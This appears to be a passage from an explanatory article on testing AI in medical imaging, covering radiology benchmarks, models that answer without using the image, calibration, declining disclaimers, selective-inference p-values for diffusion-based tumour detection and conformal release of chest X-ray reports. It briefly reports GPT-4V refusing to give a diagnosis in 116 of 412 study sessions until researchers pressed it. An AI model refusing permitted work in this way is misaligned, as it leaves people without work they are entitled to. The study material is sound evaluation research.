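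*RESPClinBench* (Bian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 196 lung nodule cases. Each case combined a chest CT image with the patient's history and test results, and the model had to assess the nodule and plan the patient's care. Of the 1,372 responses, 31.85% described an image feature or a change over time that the input did not support, and 8.16% contained a recommendation that could plausibly cause major harm. Another language model assigned these labels, so the rates include its mistakes. It also rated the responses' overall quality as good, about 19 points (out of 100) above their score on a checklist of specific steps that physicians expected, so a well-written response could still leave out something important, much as with the X-ray reports.

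*ABRA* (2026) tests image reading separately from the other steps of the job. Models operate radiology viewing software and submit results, including BI-RADS categories, the standard 0-to-6 scale for grading breast images. GPT-5.4 scored a perfect 1.00 on the BI-RADS tasks when the benchmark supplied the correct findings, but 0.32 when it had to find them itself. The best model in the second condition, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.64. The models could use the software, and most of their errors were in reading the images.

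The gap is wider for microscope images. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and five other models on many visual tasks. GPT-6 Astra accurately located the pancreas in an abdominal CT scan, and the models did well at general medical image understanding. But on microscopy and pathology (the study of tissue samples), the six models scored between 14.1 and 23.8, compared with 57.1 for specialist models and 82.0 for humans. A model's good score on one kind of medical image is therefore little evidence of how well it will do on another.

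### Right answers without the image

A model can sometimes work out the answer from the question alone. If a question mentions a 66-year-old woman with sudden breathlessness and a fast heartbeat, a clot in the lung is a reasonable guess without seeing the scan. Radiologists also use the patient's history, but they have to notice when the image contradicts it.

Huppertz and colleagues tested whether GPT-4V was relying on patients' details instead of reading their scans. They took 47 scans that it had misread without the details and diagnosed correctly with them, then replaced each with a normal scan of the same type and kept the details the same. GPT-4V correctly called the scan normal in only four cases. In most of the 47 cases, its earlier correct diagnosis had probably come from the details rather than the image.

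Newer models do something similar when they receive no image at all. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that they often describe a picture nobody has supplied and then reason from it. The paper defines a "mirage-score":

mirage-score = accuracy without the images / accuracy with the images

A model that gets 60% of the questions right with the images and 45% without them has a mirage-score of 0.75. Every mirage-score in the tests was above 0.5, so the models kept more than half of their accuracy without the images. Accuracy without images was especially close to accuracy with them on medical benchmarks.

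*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for this. Developers train a model by reducing its loss, a penalty that is larger when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. The paper compares the best possible model with the best model that ignores the image:

L(ignores the image) − L(best) = β

Here β is the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If β is close to zero, a model can ignore the image and still do almost as well in training. Suppose the answer to "Is there a collapsed lung?" is "no" in 95% of the training examples. The uncertainty left after reading the question is

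−0.95 · log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 · log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits,

compared with 1 bit for a question whose answers are evenly split. The image cannot remove more uncertainty than there is, so for this question the model has little to gain in training from looking at the X-ray. Those few "yes" cases are also the ones that matter most to patients.

The paper also tested five commercial models without images. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one of the five answered correctly, a figure that includes lucky guesses and is higher than any single model's would be. Adding the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points, depending on which of the ten subject areas was tested. On the Japanese radiology board exam, o3 scored 67% from the text alone and 72% with the images, according to AuntMinnie's *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam*. A reader who saw only the 72% could easily mistake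 it for a measure of how well o3 reads scans.

Swapping an image is a better test of whether a model uses it than withholding the image, which shows only that a question can be answered without it. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked several systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then replaced the X-rays with ones for which the right answer was the opposite. A system that relied on the image should have changed its answer each time. Four systems used the image, but after the swap they kept about half of their originally correct answers, which were now wrong. Another answered "yes" whatever the image, and another changed its answers in ways unrelated to the correct ones. A medical language model that received only the text of the questions scored 55.3%, higher than two of the systems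 that received the X-rays. On questions where the image was necessary, the best system beat the text-only model by only 10.4% in balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

### Test cases the model has seen before

Companies train general-purpose models on huge amounts of material from the internet, which can include published exam questions and teaching cases along with their answers. A model may then get a test case right because the case was in its training data, and its score would be weak evidence of how well it would do on a new patient.

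Researchers can test whether a model has memorised exam questions by revising them. If it has, its accuracy should fall on the revised versions. *Performance comparison of cutting-edge large language models* compared seven models on original and revised versions of image questions drawn from 106 publicly available questions from the US radiology in-training exam. This test is less informative if the image stays the same, because the model may also have memorised the image and its diagnosis.

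It is safer to use cases that have never been published. The Aachen team took its images from the hospital's own archive, partly because the test images in earlier studies may have been in GPT-4V's training data. Some of those studies had found GPT-4V on a par with physicians. The RadLE team collected cases from radiologists at several institutions and ran a reverse image search, which found no copies in public datasets. It also switched off data sharing in the companies' apps and deleted the chats, to keep the companies from training later models on the images.

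The models did much worse on these private cases than on published ones. The best model in the first RadLE test scored 30%, soon after companies had advertised expert-level performance on public datasets. Prior exposure to the published cases could explain part of the difference, but RadLE's cases were also harder by design, and no study has separated the two effects.

### Different answers on different runs

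RadLE tested each model three times on the same cases. On a statistic that measures agreement between runs, GPT-5 and o3 were fairly consistent, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 were less so, and Claude Opus 4.1 did poorly. The statistic compared scores, not diagnoses, so two different wrong answers, such as "Crohn's disease" and "appendicitis", counted as agreement. The models' answers therefore probably varied more than the statistic suggests.

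Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 29.5, 26 and 30 out of 50 (59%, 52% and 60%) in three runs. The lab described these results as stable, but their spread of eight percentage points is larger than the six-point lead over trainees that the lab reported from a single run through the web interface. Rankings based on one run of 50 cases can easily change when someone repeats the test.

Answers can also change over time, because companies update online models. Huppertz and colleagues resubmitted 20 images to GPT-4V after 30 and 90 days and reported scores of 19 and then 14 out of 20. They call this diagnostic accuracy, but the scores more likely measure agreement with the first reading, since GPT-4V got fewer than a third of the diagnoses right overall. A hospital that tested such a model would not know how well it performed three months later.

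Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, tested whether agreement among 34 models indicated a correct answer on 169 text-only radiology questions. It usually did, but on 1% to 2% of the questions most models agreed on a wrong answer. When the researchers gave all the models the same reference material from a radiology knowledge base, average accuracy and agreement rose, but on 11 questions (7%) the models converged more strongly on a wrong answer. A doctor who relied on agreement alone could have missed these errors.

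### Whether models that say they are sure are right more often

A radiologist could work around many of these errors if a model's stated confidence were well calibrated, meaning that it matched how often the model was right. The evidence so far is mostly discouraging. Huppertz and colleagues asked GPT-4V to rate its certainty in each diagnosis from 0 to 10, and the ratings had no significant correlation with accuracy (ρ = 0.117, P = .776). When it gave its highest rating, 8 out of 10, it was right less than half the time. Its explanations were no more reliable. The study's radiologists judged that the findings it cited fitted its diagnosis in 92.7% of cases, but only 39% of the findings it described were visible in the image.

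In Wang and Li's later chest X-ray test, calibration errors ranged from 0.113 to 0.725, showing that some newer models are much better calibrated than others. But a low calibration error doesn't show that a model's confidence comes from the image. Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) tested this directly on two large sets of mammograms in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*. They asked four open models for the breast density or BI-RADS category, a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each option and a one-sentence explanation. They then replaced the mammogram with an unrelated photograph or a blank grey picture, or removed it. The options always included "none of the above", which was the right answer whenever there was no mammogram.

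The four models tested are small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Their confidence did not fall when the mammogram was removed. Shuffling the answer options changed the answers of most of the models, even though the mammogram was the same. On one of the two image sets, MedGemma did best, assigning the right BI-RADS category to 42.4% of the images, but always choosing the most common category would have scored 59.4%. Commercial models may behave differently.

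The written explanations in this test usually agreed with the answers, but both were often wrong. In the BI-RADS task, the share of responses in which both were wrong ranged from 56% for MedGemma to 92% for Qwen2-VL. A correct answer could also rest on a faulty reading. InternVL3 correctly put one mammogram in category 0, which means the patient needs more imaging, but described the breast as normal, which is category 1. MedGemma gave the same description and answered 1, which was marked wrong even though it followed from the description.

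Lotfinia and colleagues found that model confidence was no higher when a correct answer depended on the marked region of the X-ray. Farajiamiri and colleagues found no meaningful link between the length of a model's answer and whether it was correct.

Commercial models are improving in this respect, though unevenly. In RadLE 2.0, Claude Fable 5 led on the score that combines accuracy and confidence, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at identifying which cases to hand to a radiologist. But several leading models still made many wrong diagnoses with high confidence. A radiologist would need to know how a particular model behaves before using its confidence to decide which answers to check.

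### The disappearing disclaimer

Early chatbots often gave the cruder warning that they were not doctors. GPT-4V at first refused to answer in 116 of the 412 Aachen sessions, and the researchers had to press it for a diagnosis. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how common such warnings were in models that OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic released between 2023 and 2025. They submitted 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 skin images three times each, with questions a patient might ask, such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?" They counted a disclaimer only if the model stated that it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so a suggestion to see a doctor did not count.

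The average share of answers about images that included a disclaimer fell from 19.6% for the 2023 models to 1.05% for the 2025 models. On mammograms, the share for OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 11.7% in its May 2024 version to 1.7% in August and zero in November. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both from 2025, gave no disclaimers on any image.

Disclaimers had nearly vanished from the other three companies' 2025 models, but Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave one in 26.9% of answers about mammograms, 68.8% about chest X-rays and 26.0% about skin images. The 1.05% average apparently leaves Gemini out, because a simple average of the four 2025 models would be about 10%.

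Sharma and colleagues also found that more accurate models gave disclaimers less often (r = −0.64, P = .010). When each image type was analyzed separately, the link was strongest for mammograms (r = −0.70) and not statistically significant for chest X-rays or skin images. The correlation is across models, so it doesn't show that a model leaves out the disclaimer when its answer is right. Newer models tend to be more accurate and to give fewer disclaimers, which could produce the correlation even if neither caused the other. The researchers worry that users will overestimate models that are more accurate but still make mistakes, and they want developers to include a disclaimer in every medical answer.

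A standard disclaimer on every answer would remind patients that no doctor had checked it, but it wouldn't help them tell a right answer from a wrong one. The older disclaimers did reflect the patient's risk a little, since models gave them more often for high-risk images than for low-risk ones. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, gave one for 52% of mammograms in BI-RADS category 5, the category in the test most suggestive of cancer, compared with 34% of mammograms overall. The study used the companies' programming interfaces, and the consumer apps may show their own warnings.

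## A statistical test for tumours marked by a diffusion model

A diffusion model used to find tumours usually produces only an image, with no measure of confidence. Bright patches in the image show where the scan differs from a healthy-looking version that the model has generated. *Statistical Test on Diffusion Model-based Anomaly Detection by Selective Inference* (Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to calculate a p-value for a marked patch. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference.

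On brain MRI, the test gave a false alarm on 5% of tumour-free slices, as designed, whereas an ordinary test did so on 59%. But the new test detected only 28% of the slices that showed a tumour.

### From a scan to a marked region

In a later version of the paper, from April 2026, the team measured these rates on 934 scans from BraTS, a public collection of MRI scans from brain tumour patients. They took one horizontal slice at the same level from each scan and shrank it from 240 × 240 to 64 × 64 pixels. Annotators had outlined a tumour on 402 of the slices. The team treated the other 532 as normal and trained the diffusion model on 312 of them.

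To check a new slice, the model first adds noise to it. Adding noise in many small steps has the same effect as adding it in one large step, so the slice after t steps is

x_t = √α_t · x_0 + √(1 − α_t) · ε, with α_t = (1 − β_1)(1 − β_2) … (1 − β_t)

Here x_0 is the original slice and, as before, ε is the noise and β is its amount at each step. With more steps, α_t falls towards zero and the patient's slice disappears. The full schedule had 1,000 steps, but the team stopped at step 300, which kept the broad anatomy. The network then removed the noise in five jumps. Stopping later would have replaced more of any tumour but lost more of the patient's own anatomy.

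The software subtracts the rebuilt slice from the original and averages each pixel's difference with those of its neighbours, which evens out the noise in single pixels. It then marks every pixel where the size of this smoothed difference, E, reaches a threshold λ:

M = { pixels i for which E_i ≥ λ }

The threshold was 0.6 for the brain scans, on a scale where the brightness of tumour-free brain tissue has a standard deviation of 1.

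The test compares the average brightness of the marked pixels with the average brightness of the same pixels in a reference image:

T = (average of X_i over M) − (average of X_i^ref over M)

If the model marks 50 pixels, and they average 1.4 in the patient's slice and 0.9 in the reference, then T = 0.5. The null hypothesis is that the two true averages are equal and the gap comes from noise. The test uses the rebuilt slice only to choose which pixels to compare. In the team's separate experiments on photographs of industrial products, the reference was the average of the normal training images.

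### Why an ordinary p-value is invalid here

An ordinary p-value assumes that the researcher chose the comparison before looking at the data. Here the model selects pixels because they look unusual, so they will also look unusual in the test.

Suppose an instrument produces readings that are pure noise, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and reports only those above 2.0. It reports a reading of 2.1. The ordinary one-sided p-value is the chance that noise exceeds 2.1, which is 0.018, and a researcher using the usual 5% level would call the reading significant. But every reported reading is above 2.0, so every one of them would pass. The useful question is how often a reading exceeds 2.1 among those that exceed 2.0:

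selective p = P(X > 2.1) / P(X > 2.0) = 0.0179 / 0.0228 ≈ 0.79

So a reading of 2.1 is unremarkable for this instrument. The table shows how large a reading must be to count as evidence.

| Reported reading | Ordinary p | Selective p |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.018 | 0.79 |
| 2.5 | 0.006 | 0.27 |
| 3.0 | 0.001 | 0.059 |
| 3.1 | 0.001 | 0.043 |
| 3.5 | 0.0002 | 0.010 |

The problem grows with the number of pixels. In a 64 × 64 image of pure noise, about 93 of the 4,096 pixels will exceed 2.0 by chance, and those 93 will average about 2.4. The average of 93 pixels chosen beforehand would be close to zero, with a standard error of 0.10. An ordinary test would therefore place the average of the marked pixels about 23 standard errors from zero and give a p-value near zero.

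*Statistical Test for Anomaly Detections by Variational Auto-Encoders* (Miwa, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example from real scans. A variational autoencoder, a different kind of generative model, marked a region on a brain slice without a tumour. The ordinary p-value was 0.000, which would have made the region look like a certain finding, but the selective p-value was 0.668. On a slice with a tumour, both p-values were 0.000.

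Statisticians call this mistake double dipping, because the researcher uses the same data to choose a hypothesis and to test it. It is common outside medicine too. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that chooses between two analyses after inspecting the data. A nominal 5% test then gives a false positive 9.75% of the time, the chance that at least one of two independent 5% tests gives one (1 − 0.95²).

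### Why the usual corrections fail

When researchers test many hypotheses, they often use the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of hypotheses. If a researcher tests 20 drugs, the result for any one of them therefore needs a p-value below 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025 to be significant. The method is simple and always keeps the false positive rate below 5%.

A diffusion model can mark any set of pixels as a tumour, which makes it difficult to count the hypotheses being tested. Each pixel is either inside the marked region or outside it, so an image with n pixels has 2ⁿ possible regions. For a 64 × 64 slice, that is 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, a number with more than 1,200 digits. If the test corrected for that many hypotheses, a marked region would have to lie about 75 standard errors from the reference for the p-value to fall below 0.05, so the correction would prevent nearly all detections,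 including true ones.

Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025) explain in *si4onnx*, a paper on software for such tests, why two other standard remedies also fail. A permutation test shuffles the pixels many times and checks how often a shuffled image gives as large a difference. But if a few pixels are very bright, the model may mark regions in the shuffled images too, so they don't reliably show what noise alone would produce. Data splitting uses half the data to choose the hypothesis and the other half to test it, which is impossible when the data are a single image.

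### Comparing only with images that give the same region

Selective inference solves the problem in the way the instrument example did. It compares the observed difference only with those that would have arisen in images where the model marked exactly the same region. The selective p-value is

p_selective = P( |T| > |T_obs| given that M = M_obs and Q = Q_obs )

where the probability assumes that the null hypothesis is true. T_obs is the difference actually observed and M_obs is the region actually marked. Q stands for everything in the patient's slice and the reference that has no bearing on the size of the difference. The team holds Q fixed to make the calculation manageable.

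If the null hypothesis is true, this p-value falls below 0.05 exactly 5% of the time for any given region. Averaging over all the regions the model might have marked still gives 5%, so the overall false positive rate is also 5%.

Once M and Q are fixed, only one number can vary, namely the difference itself, which the paper calls z. It works like a slider. If the noise in each pixel is independent, raising z by 1 brightens the marked pixels by 0.5 in the patient's slice and darkens them by 0.5 in the reference, while everything else stays the same. Every image that the test needs to consider lies somewhere along this slider:

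X(z) = a + b · z

With no selection, z would follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution centred on zero. But at some slider positions, the model would mark a different region, and the test has to leave those positions out. The remaining positions form a set 𝒵, and z follows a truncated Gaussian, a bell curve with everything outside 𝒵 cut away. The formula then becomes

p_selective = P( |Z| > |z_obs| given that Z is in 𝒵 )

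Take the 50-pixel region from before, and suppose that the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of 1. The difference then has a standard deviation of √(2/50) = 0.2, so the observed 0.5 is 2.5 standard deviations from zero, and the ordinary two-sided p-value is 0.012. Now suppose that the model marks this same region only when z is between 0.2 and 0.6, or 1 to 3 standard deviations. The selective p-value is the chance of falling between 2.5 and 3 standard deviations divided by the chance of falling between 1 and 3:

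0.00486 / 0.1573 ≈ 0.031

In this example the region is still significant. If the model had marked it only when the slider was between 2 and 3 standard deviations, the p-value would have been 0.00486 / 0.0214 ≈ 0.23. The result therefore depends on how far the slider can move without changing the region, so the software has to search the slider's whole range.

### The search along one line

A neural network is usually too complicated for anyone to work out which inputs would give a particular output. Katsuoka and colleagues avoid this problem by using only piecewise-linear components, whose graphs consist of straight segments joined at corners. The most common one, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Adding the noise is also linear, as long as the random numbers stay the same, and so is averaging neighbouring pixels. A chain of piecewise-linear steps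 is itself piecewise linear, so the smoothed difference is a piecewise-linear function of the scan.

On each segment, the software uses simple algebra to find where the marked region could change. If a pixel's smoothed difference is 0.5z + 0.4 and the threshold is 0.6, the pixel joins the region when z reaches 0.4. Doing this for every pixel gives an interval of z within which the network stays on the same segments and the marked region cannot change. The software then moves just past the end of that interval, runs the model again, checks whether the region is still the original one, and repeats the calculation. The search covers 10 standard deviations beyond the observed difference on either side, since the chance that z lies further out is negligible.

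A quicker version of the test stops after the interval that contains the observed difference. Its false positive rate is still correct, but it ignores other stretches of the slider that would give the same region, which can raise a p-value from 0.031 to 0.23. The full search recovers the lost power (sensitivity).

The search takes a lot of computation. In theory, the number of segments grows exponentially with the size of the network, though according to the *si4onnx* paper the computation needed in practice does not necessarily grow that fast. The Nagoya team ran its experiments on a 48-core processor with 768 GB of memory, using images far smaller than a clinical scan.

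Because the random numbers have to stay fixed, each p-value also applies to only one run of the model. A second run with different noise could mark a slightly different region and give a different p-value. Both p-values would be valid, but a clinic that ran the model several times and kept the smallest would be double dipping again.

### False alarms and missed tumours on brain MRI

The team first tried the method on artificial images, where they knew the truth. They generated 1,000 images of pure noise at each of four sizes, from 64 to 4,096 pixels, and applied each test at the 5% level. The ordinary test and the permutation test produced too many false positives. The new test kept the false positive rate at 5%, and the Bonferroni correction kept it below 5%. When the team added a bright patch to the images, the new test had the highest power of the methods with a valid false positive rate.

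The brain MRI results follow the same pattern.

| Test at the 5% level | False positive rate on tumour-free slices | Power on slices with a tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 0.59 | not meaningful, because the test is invalid |
| Bonferroni correction | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| New test | 0.05 | 0.28 |

The false positive rate is less certain than it appears in the table, because at most 220 tumour-free slices were left for testing after training. If the team used each slice once, a measured rate of 5% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 3% to 9%, still far below 59%.

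The "normal" slices, on which the annotators had outlined nothing, also came from people with brain tumours, since everyone in BraTS has one. A tumour elsewhere in the head can press on healthy tissue, so these slices may differ from those of a healthy person. *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (2025), a review of eight years of research, notes that detection can degrade significantly even when only 3% of the training images are diseased.

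The power on new patients could also be lower than 28% because of how the team prepared the scans. To put the scans on a common brightness scale, the team used each scan's mean and variance, calculated from brain pixels outside the annotators' outline of the tumour. Clinics would not have that outline in advance. Including the tumour's pixels would probably raise the mean and variance, making the tumour stand out less.

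Tumours are relatively easy to detect. The same review found that brain tumours, which are typically large and confined to one area, generally gave the best detection results in this kind of research. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging*, a survey, reports that diffusion models that process a whole image at once are often insensitive to small or subtle abnormalities. Each pixel in the shrunken slices also replaces about 14 original ones, so a very small lesion might fill only one or two pixels.

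### The trade-off between false alarms and power

At a fixed sample size, any test can detect more real findings only by producing more false alarms. The instrument example shows how steep this trade-off can be after selection. Suppose there is now a real signal, so readings average 2.0 instead of 0, and the instrument still reports only those above 2.0.

| False positive rate the user accepts | Reading needed | Share of reported real signals that pass |
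|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5 | 13% |
| 5% | 3.05 | 29% |
| 20% | 2.6 | 54% |

The selective test requires strong evidence because choosing the region has already used up much of the evidence in the image. Niihori, Katsuoka and colleagues point out in *Statistically Significant k-Nearest Neighbors Anomaly Detection by Selective Inference* (2025) that each extra condition added to make the calculation tractable tends to reduce power, though it leaves the false positive rate unchanged.

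In a clinic, the share of alarms that are correct depends on both rates and on how common tumours are. Suppose a hospital applies the test to 1,000 slices, 200 of which show a tumour, and the BraTS rates hold for each slice. The test would raise 56 correct alarms and 40 false ones, so 58% of its alarms would be correct. The ordinary test would raise 472 false alarms on the same slices, and radiologists would have to check each of them.

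The test would not flag the other 904 slices, but 144 of them (16%) would show a tumour. The rate before the test was 20%, so a large p-value is very little reassurance. A radiologist could treat a small p-value as a reason to look at a patch sooner, but could not safely dismiss a patch because of a large one.

Each BraTS scan has 155 slices, so if a hospital tested all of them at the 5% level, a healthy patient would get about eight false alarms on average. (The real figure would be somewhat lower, because slices at the edges contain little or no brain.) A Bonferroni correction would be sensible here, because 155 is a manageable number of tests, but each slice would then need a p-value below 0.0003, and the test's power would fall well below 28%.

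The test also cannot help with a tumour that the diffusion model never marks. *Image-conditioned latent rectified flow models for 3D medical anomaly localisation* explains that powerful generative models tend to rebuild the abnormal region as well, which leaves no marked region to test.

### What the p-value assumes

The null hypothesis concerns average brightness, which is only loosely related to whether the patient has a tumour. Healthy people's brains differ in shape, and a marked region might lie over a fluid-filled ventricle that is larger in the patient than in the reference. The true brightness would then differ, and the test would correctly reject the null hypothesis even though there was no tumour. The test can also miss a tumour that has both bright and dark parts, because its average brightness may match the reference. A p-value of 0.03 therefore does not mean that there is a 97%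 chance of a tumour.

The calculation also treats an image as a fixed true picture plus normally distributed random noise. Niihori and colleagues, who make the same assumption, consider it suitable for industrial inspection but "restrictive in fields like social or life sciences", where researchers often don't know the noise distribution. Katsuoka and colleagues tested slight violations of the assumption using four other families of distributions, some lopsided and some with heavier tails. The test still controlled the false positive rate, but the largest departure they tried was small, at 0.04 on a scale that measures the average shift needed to turn one distribution into the other. Noise in a real scanner could differ more from a normal distribution.

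The test also requires the covariance of the noise, which describes how much each pixel varies and how closely neighbouring pixels vary together. The team estimated it from normal images not used for training. An estimate from one scanner may be wrong for another. In the instrument example, if the true standard deviation of the noise were 1.2 instead of the assumed 1.0, the false positive rate among reported readings would rise from 5% to about 12%. A hospital would therefore need to estimate the covariance on its own scanners, and again whenever it changed a scanner or its settings.

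On the other hand, the test doesn't require a good diffusion model. A model trained on a narrow group of healthy people may mark too many patches in healthy tissue, but the p-value takes the marking process into account. A poor model reduces the test's power, but the 5% guarantee still holds as long as the other assumptions do. The method also needs no diseased examples to set its error rate, whereas conformal prediction, another way to control errors, relies on a set of cases with known answers.

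The restriction to piecewise-linear networks excludes many image generators, which often use smooth activation functions instead of the ReLU. Miwa and colleagues argue that this is not a practical problem for simple functions, because enough short straight segments can closely approximate any smooth curve. Using more segments also makes the search longer.

### Tests for other image models

The same approach works for other ways of picking out a region. Most of these tests come from overlapping groups around Ichiro Takeuchi at Nagoya. *Computing Valid p-values for Image Segmentation by Selective Inference* (2019) dealt with older software that separates an object from its background by brightness or the similarity of neighbouring pixels. *Quantifying Statistical Significance of Neural Network-based Image Segmentation by Selective Inference* (2020) extended the approach to neural networks that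 outline objects. In *Statistical Test for Explainable AI*, Takeuchi presents a version for the regions that a brain tumour classifier highlights to explain its prediction.

The test by Miwa and colleagues is the most similar to the diffusion test. It applies to variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild it from them. The test compares the marked region with the rest of the same slice, so it needs no reference image. But the brightness of normal brain tissue varies, so a region can differ from its surroundings without being diseased. Miwa and colleagues measured the test's error rates on artificial images, and for brain scans they show example slices.

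Niihori and colleagues do not use a generated image. Their method finds the normal images most similar to the new image and tests whether the new image differs from their average. On photographs of industrial products, the test kept the false positive rate below 5% and had more power than its competitors, while the Bonferroni correction detected almost nothing. The method can also account for a setting that the software chooses from the data, such as how many similar images to use. The diffusion test's guarantee assumes that the threshold λ was fixed beforehand, so a team that adjusted λ for each patient until a convincing patch appeared would need to include that choice in the calculation.

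Until 2025, researchers had to derive the test separately for each new model. The *si4onnx* software automates this derivation for piecewise-linear networks saved in a common file format. Users can choose how to find the region and whether to compare it with the rest of the image, its immediate surroundings or a reference image. In one demonstration on a 16 × 16 image of pure noise, the ordinary p-value was 0.093, the selective p-value was 0.429 and the Bonferroni-corrected p-value was 1.0.

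Later work has extended selective inference. *Statistical Inference for Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection after Representation Learning-based Domain Adaptation* (2025) tests for anomalies after software has adjusted data from one source to resemble data from another, a problem hospitals will recognise. *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (2026) tests whether groups that a neural network finds in data are real. *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference* (2026) widens the class of algorithms that the method can handle, with variable selection as its main application.

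Models for finding lesions have moved from small, flat slices to whole three-dimensional scans, and researchers usually judge them by other measures, most commonly the Dice score. This is twice the overlap between the marked region and the true lesion, divided by the sum of their sizes, so a score of 1 means a perfect match. *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025), a comparison of many methods across several hospitals, found that models that rebuild a healthy image, many of them diffusion models, did best overall, but that methods that compare extracted image features did better on data from unfamiliar sources.

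That comparison reported the best Dice score that any threshold could achieve on the test images, which it describes as standard practice in the field but open to bias. *Unsupervised Brain Anomaly Detection as a Bayesian Inverse Problem with Diffusion Prior* used the same kind of score on 1,251 tumour patients. A hospital has to fix its threshold before it knows where the lesions are, so it would probably do worse. A best-case Dice score also doesn't measure how often a model marks something in a healthy person, which the selective test addresses.

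Katsuoka and colleagues worked with stored images and report no reader study or clinical trial. Diffusion models themselves are closer to clinical use than the test is. *MammoDiff* applied one to a hospital's own mammograms, using a separate classifier network to steer the generated image towards a healthy appearance. A selective test for such a system would also have to account for the classifier, because it helps determine which pixels the system marks.

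## Releasing only the chest X-ray reports that pass an error-rate rule

The selective test for tumours depends on a statistical model of image noise, and nobody has a comparable model of errors in written reports. Conformal prediction doesn't need one, because it uses past cases with known answers to turn a model's scores into a guaranteed error rate. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) applies it to machine-written chest X-ray reports. Its rule releases some of the reports in a batch and leaves the other X-rays to a radiologist. The hospital chooses an error level, such as 10%, and on average at most that share of the released reports is unacceptable.

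The proof holds for any report-writing model, and a few hundred reference cases are enough to apply it. But the guarantee covers only what the software counts as acceptable. It holds only on average across patients, and it fails when the patients or scanners change.

### Predicting which reports are acceptable

The team trained a small model to write reports, using 43,300 cases from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays and reports from a Boston hospital. They set aside other X-rays from the collection as reference cases. For each one, a program called CheXbert marked 14 labels, such as fluid around the lung, as positive or not in both the generated report and the radiologist's report. The generated report counted as acceptable if at least 12 of the 14 labels matched.

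A new X-ray has no radiologist's report to compare with, so the method needs a score that predicts whether the generated report is acceptable. The team had the model write ten reports for each X-ray and kept the first as the draft. If the ten reports differ widely, the draft is less likely to be right. A logistic regression combined several measures of agreement among the ten into a score between 0 and 1 for each draft. Word overlap was one of the most useful measures. Measures from a second model, which judged whether one report implied or contradicted another, did slightly worse, perhaps because the reports are long.

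The report-writing model could not rate its own confidence. Language models could do so in the team's parallel tests on trivia questions, but a rule that used their ratings without adjustment let through more wrong answers than it was supposed to.

With 500 reference cases, the team used 100 to tune the agreement measures and 250 to train the score, and kept the other 150 as a calibration set.

### From past mistakes to a p-value

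The calibration set shows how often an unacceptable report gets a high score. For each new report, the method calculates

p = (1 + number of unacceptable calibration reports that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

where n is the size of the calibration set. Suppose there are 999 calibration cases and a new report scores 0.80. If 30 of the unacceptable calibration reports scored 0.80 or more, then p = 31 / 1,000 = 0.031.

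The calculation is valid if the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. The new report is then equally likely to be any one of the 1,000 reports. It can be unacceptable and have a p-value of 0.031 or less only if it is among the 31 highest-scoring unacceptable reports, and the chance of that is at most 31 in 1,000.

Repeated X-rays of one patient break this condition because they resemble each other more than other cases. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026) therefore used only each patient's first examination, which reduced the sample from 3,269 examinations to 293.

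A report can have a small p-value and still probably be unacceptable. Suppose that only 40 of the 999 calibration reports scored 0.80 or more, and 30 of those were unacceptable. A new report that scores 0.80 still has a p-value of 0.031, although three-quarters of the calibration reports with such scores were unacceptable. The method also has to account for how many reports in the new batch score that high.

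### Choosing which reports in a batch to release

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard way to control the false discovery rate, selects which reports to release. It sorts the p-values of the m reports in a batch from smallest to largest and compares the p-value at rank k with the limit α · k / m, where α is the chosen error level. It then releases every report up to the last rank at which the p-value is within its limit.

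Take a batch of ten reports and an error level of 10%.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | yes |
| 3 | 0.031 | 0.03 | yes |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 | yes |
| 5 | 0.049 | 0.05 | yes |
| 6 | 0.071 | 0.06 | no |
| 7 to 10 | above 0.15 | 0.07 to 0.10 | no |

The last p-value within its limit is at rank 5, so the hospital releases five reports. The p-value at rank 3 is slightly above its limit, but the hospital still releases that report because reports further down the list pass. In a batch of ten, the expected number of unacceptable reports with a p-value of 0.049 or less is at most 10 × 0.049 = 0.49, which is just under 10% of the five released reports.

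Whether a report is released therefore depends on the rest of the batch. If the other nine p-values had all been above 0.15, the report with a p-value of 0.031 would have ranked first, where the limit is 0.01, and the radiologist would have had to read all ten X-rays. A hospital that wants each report as soon as the X-ray is taken would still have to wait for a batch to form.

The 10% is an average over many batches and calibration sets. In this batch, one unacceptable report among the five would already be 20%.

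### How many reports the method releases

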